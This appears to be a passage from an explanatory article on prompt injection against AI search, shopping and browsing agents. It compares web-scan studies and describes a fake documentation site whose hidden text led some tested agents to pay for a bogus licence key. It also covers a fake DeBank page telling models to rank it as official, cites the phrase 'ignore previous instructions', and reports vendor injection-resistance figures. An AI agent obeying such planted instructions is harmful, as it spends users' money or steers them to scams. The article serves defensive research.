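Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials on 13 models to measure how often the models complied with the injections. The highest rate was 8 percent, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the format preserved the page's structure, compliance fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent. Plain text is closer to the input in the pipeline studies, where systems retrieve passages or product descriptions without the original page layout.

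### What a phrase search misses

All three scans began by searching for known phrases. Forcepoint used four, while Khodayari and colleagues expanded a set from earlier work into 3,963 variants. That approach can find commands with unusual wording, but it cannot find an invented buyer's account of wearing the boots in the rain, because the account contains no command. The polished promotional text that Google found must also have matched one of Google's search patterns.

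The scans' results depend partly on their methods. Khodayari and colleagues classify 99 percent of their cases as direct attempts to replace the model's task, but most of their search phrases describe that kind of attempt. The scans show that crude commands exist on the web, but not how common naturally worded injections are. Google acknowledges that its approach could miss uncommon wording.

A better search would be difficult. Khodayari and colleagues considered perplexity and machine-learning detectors, but found that they required too much computation for so many pages. Perplexity would also have missed most CORE reviews. Yu and colleagues' persuasion detector has a 1.2 percent false-positive rate, so scanning 1.2 billion honest pages with it would produce about 14 million false alarms. Anyone checking a flagged, enthusiastic product review would still need to know who wrote it and why.

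### A live payment scam

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) examines a site that poses as documentation for a software library. According to the site, developers need a three-dollar licence key to fix an error. The page contains hidden instructions for AI agents to buy the key and a visible request for human visitors to make the same payment. The hidden instructions fit the page better than a generic command to ignore previous instructions would, because they present the payment as a step in the user's task.

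The attacker also filled the page's code with search terms related to the library and common programming errors, to make the page easier to find. These terms serve the same purpose as the trigger fragments in Chang and colleagues' study. The library is fake, so the page would face little competition from genuine pages in searches for the library's name.

Zscaler, a security company, built an agent with browsing and payment tools and ran it in a sandbox with 26 different models. Four of the models (15 percent) made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler does not report how many times it ran each model, so the share of attempts that ended in payment is unknown. The agent had no spending limit, which a real payment tool probably would have. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that attackers may ask for small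 amounts to stay within such limits.

Zscaler instructed the agent to browse and read documentation, but does not state whether the agent searched for the site or started from its address. Zscaler describes the test as measuring how the agent "performs against these websites", which suggests that it started from the address. The result is therefore best read as a rate for models that have already reached the page.

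In a second test, the researchers put text from a site impersonating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, directly in the prompt and asked the models which addresses were trustworthy. Hidden text on the fake site instructed models to treat it as the official one and rank it first. No model accepted the fake site when the real DeBank site was also in the prompt. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared alongside other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone.

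Neither test shows that anyone has lost money through an AI agent. The cryptocurrency wallet in the payment scam had received funds, but in larger amounts than the page requested, and Zscaler suspects that they came from earlier attacks. SC Media points out that the payment code has the excessive comments typical of AI-generated code. This hints that the attacker had help from a language model with the code, but it doesn't show whether a model also wrote the injection.

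### How newer models perform

Developers test their models against injections before release. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic reports that the model's largest safety gains as an agent were in resisting injections during coding, computer use and browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives some of the figures. The table compares them with results for two earlier models, taken from VentureBeat and from Anthropic's account of its browser defences.

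| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser, attacks the model encountered | 8.0%, or 1.4% with improved safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, single attempts | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same general test | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |

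Only the two Gray Swan results are directly comparable, because the others differ in setting, number of attempts and safeguards. VentureBeat stresses how much the setting matters, and its headline figure is 31 percent for Opus 4.8 in a browser before safeguards. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 percent in similar scenarios.

Chen and colleagues' independent tests of browsing agents were less reassuring, even for Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant model. The results do not contradict Anthropic's, because Sonnet 5 is a different model from Opus 5 and the attacker had more attempts than in the Gray Swan test.

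None of these figures measures whether a search system would return the attacked page. Anthropic calculated its browser rates for Opus 4.5 and earlier models as a share of the attacks each model encountered, so an injection on a page the model never opened would not count. These rates therefore correspond to the last stage of the product pipeline.

The pipeline studies used older or smaller models, such as Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o. If a current model ignores nearly every planted command, many of the attacks in those studies should fail once they reach it. But a model that resists commands may still be swayed by an invented review, and in CORE's original tests, using a larger model than Qwen3-8B did not prevent this.

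The reranker's resistance to injections also matters, because a shop could use a leading model to write its recommendations and a cheaper one to rank the products. An injection could then influence the ranking even if the leading model resisted it.

Repeating the product study with newer models would help, but Yin and colleagues explain why the results would be hard to compare. They chose their target products by rank before the attack, and each model ranks the products differently, so a new model would have different products in sixth and tenth place. Researchers could instead attack the same products on every model, but would then have to account for their different starting ranks.

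### What deployed search adds

Shopping assistants are already widely used. Yin and colleagues note that Amazon reports that customers who use its assistant, Rufus, are over 60 percent more likely to complete a purchase. People who already intend to buy may be more likely to use it, however. Such systems can draw on much more than a listing's title and bullet points. Yin and colleagues name several features their pipeline lacked, but did not measure the effect of any. The last column gives the closest evidence from the other tests.

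| Feature | Possible effect on an attack | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Customer ratings | Limit how far new text can lift a poor product | No direct measurement in these pipeline tests |
| Sales history | Favours established products, whatever their text | No direct measurement in these pipeline tests |
| Site or brand reputation | Puts unknown sources at a disadvantage | No model trusted the fake DeBank site when it also had the real one |
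| Query rewriting | Breaks a close match with the user's words, or creates a new one | Rewording cost planted documents under 10 points of retrieval on most of Chang and colleagues' collections |
| Output checks | Block a suspicious answer or action | Safeguards lowered Anthropic's rates, but the figures do not isolate checks on output |

Ratings and sales history would probably weaken the CORE attacks. In the earlier illustration, the buyer's account raised the boots' text similarity from 0.80 to 0.87. If a shop averaged text similarity with a score based on sales and ratings, and that second score stayed the same, the combined score would rise by only 0.035.

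The same weighting also reduces the penalty for irrelevant text. The coffee command lowered the boots' similarity from 0.80 to 0.64, but it would lower the combined score by only 0.08. A popular product could therefore keep its place despite a command that would have removed it from the results of a text-only search. The command would still lower an unpopular product's already low rank. Trusted signals might make instruction overrides more successful than they were in the product study when the attacker controls a popular listing.

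Site reputation has a similar weakness. It should count against a newly registered domain, but an attacker who can post a comment or job advert on a well-known site may benefit from that site's reputation.

Query rewriting could also help either side. The CORE-reason texts could lose some of their advantage, as emails that copied the user's question did in one of Chang and colleagues' agent tests. A natural review should lose less of its advantage than the CORE-reason texts.

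Output checks work best against attacks with a visibly harmful result, such as an unexpected payment or a message containing private data. If an injected review moves the boots into the top three, the answer is an ordinary recommendation of a real product, so a check limited to the answer would be unlikely to block it.
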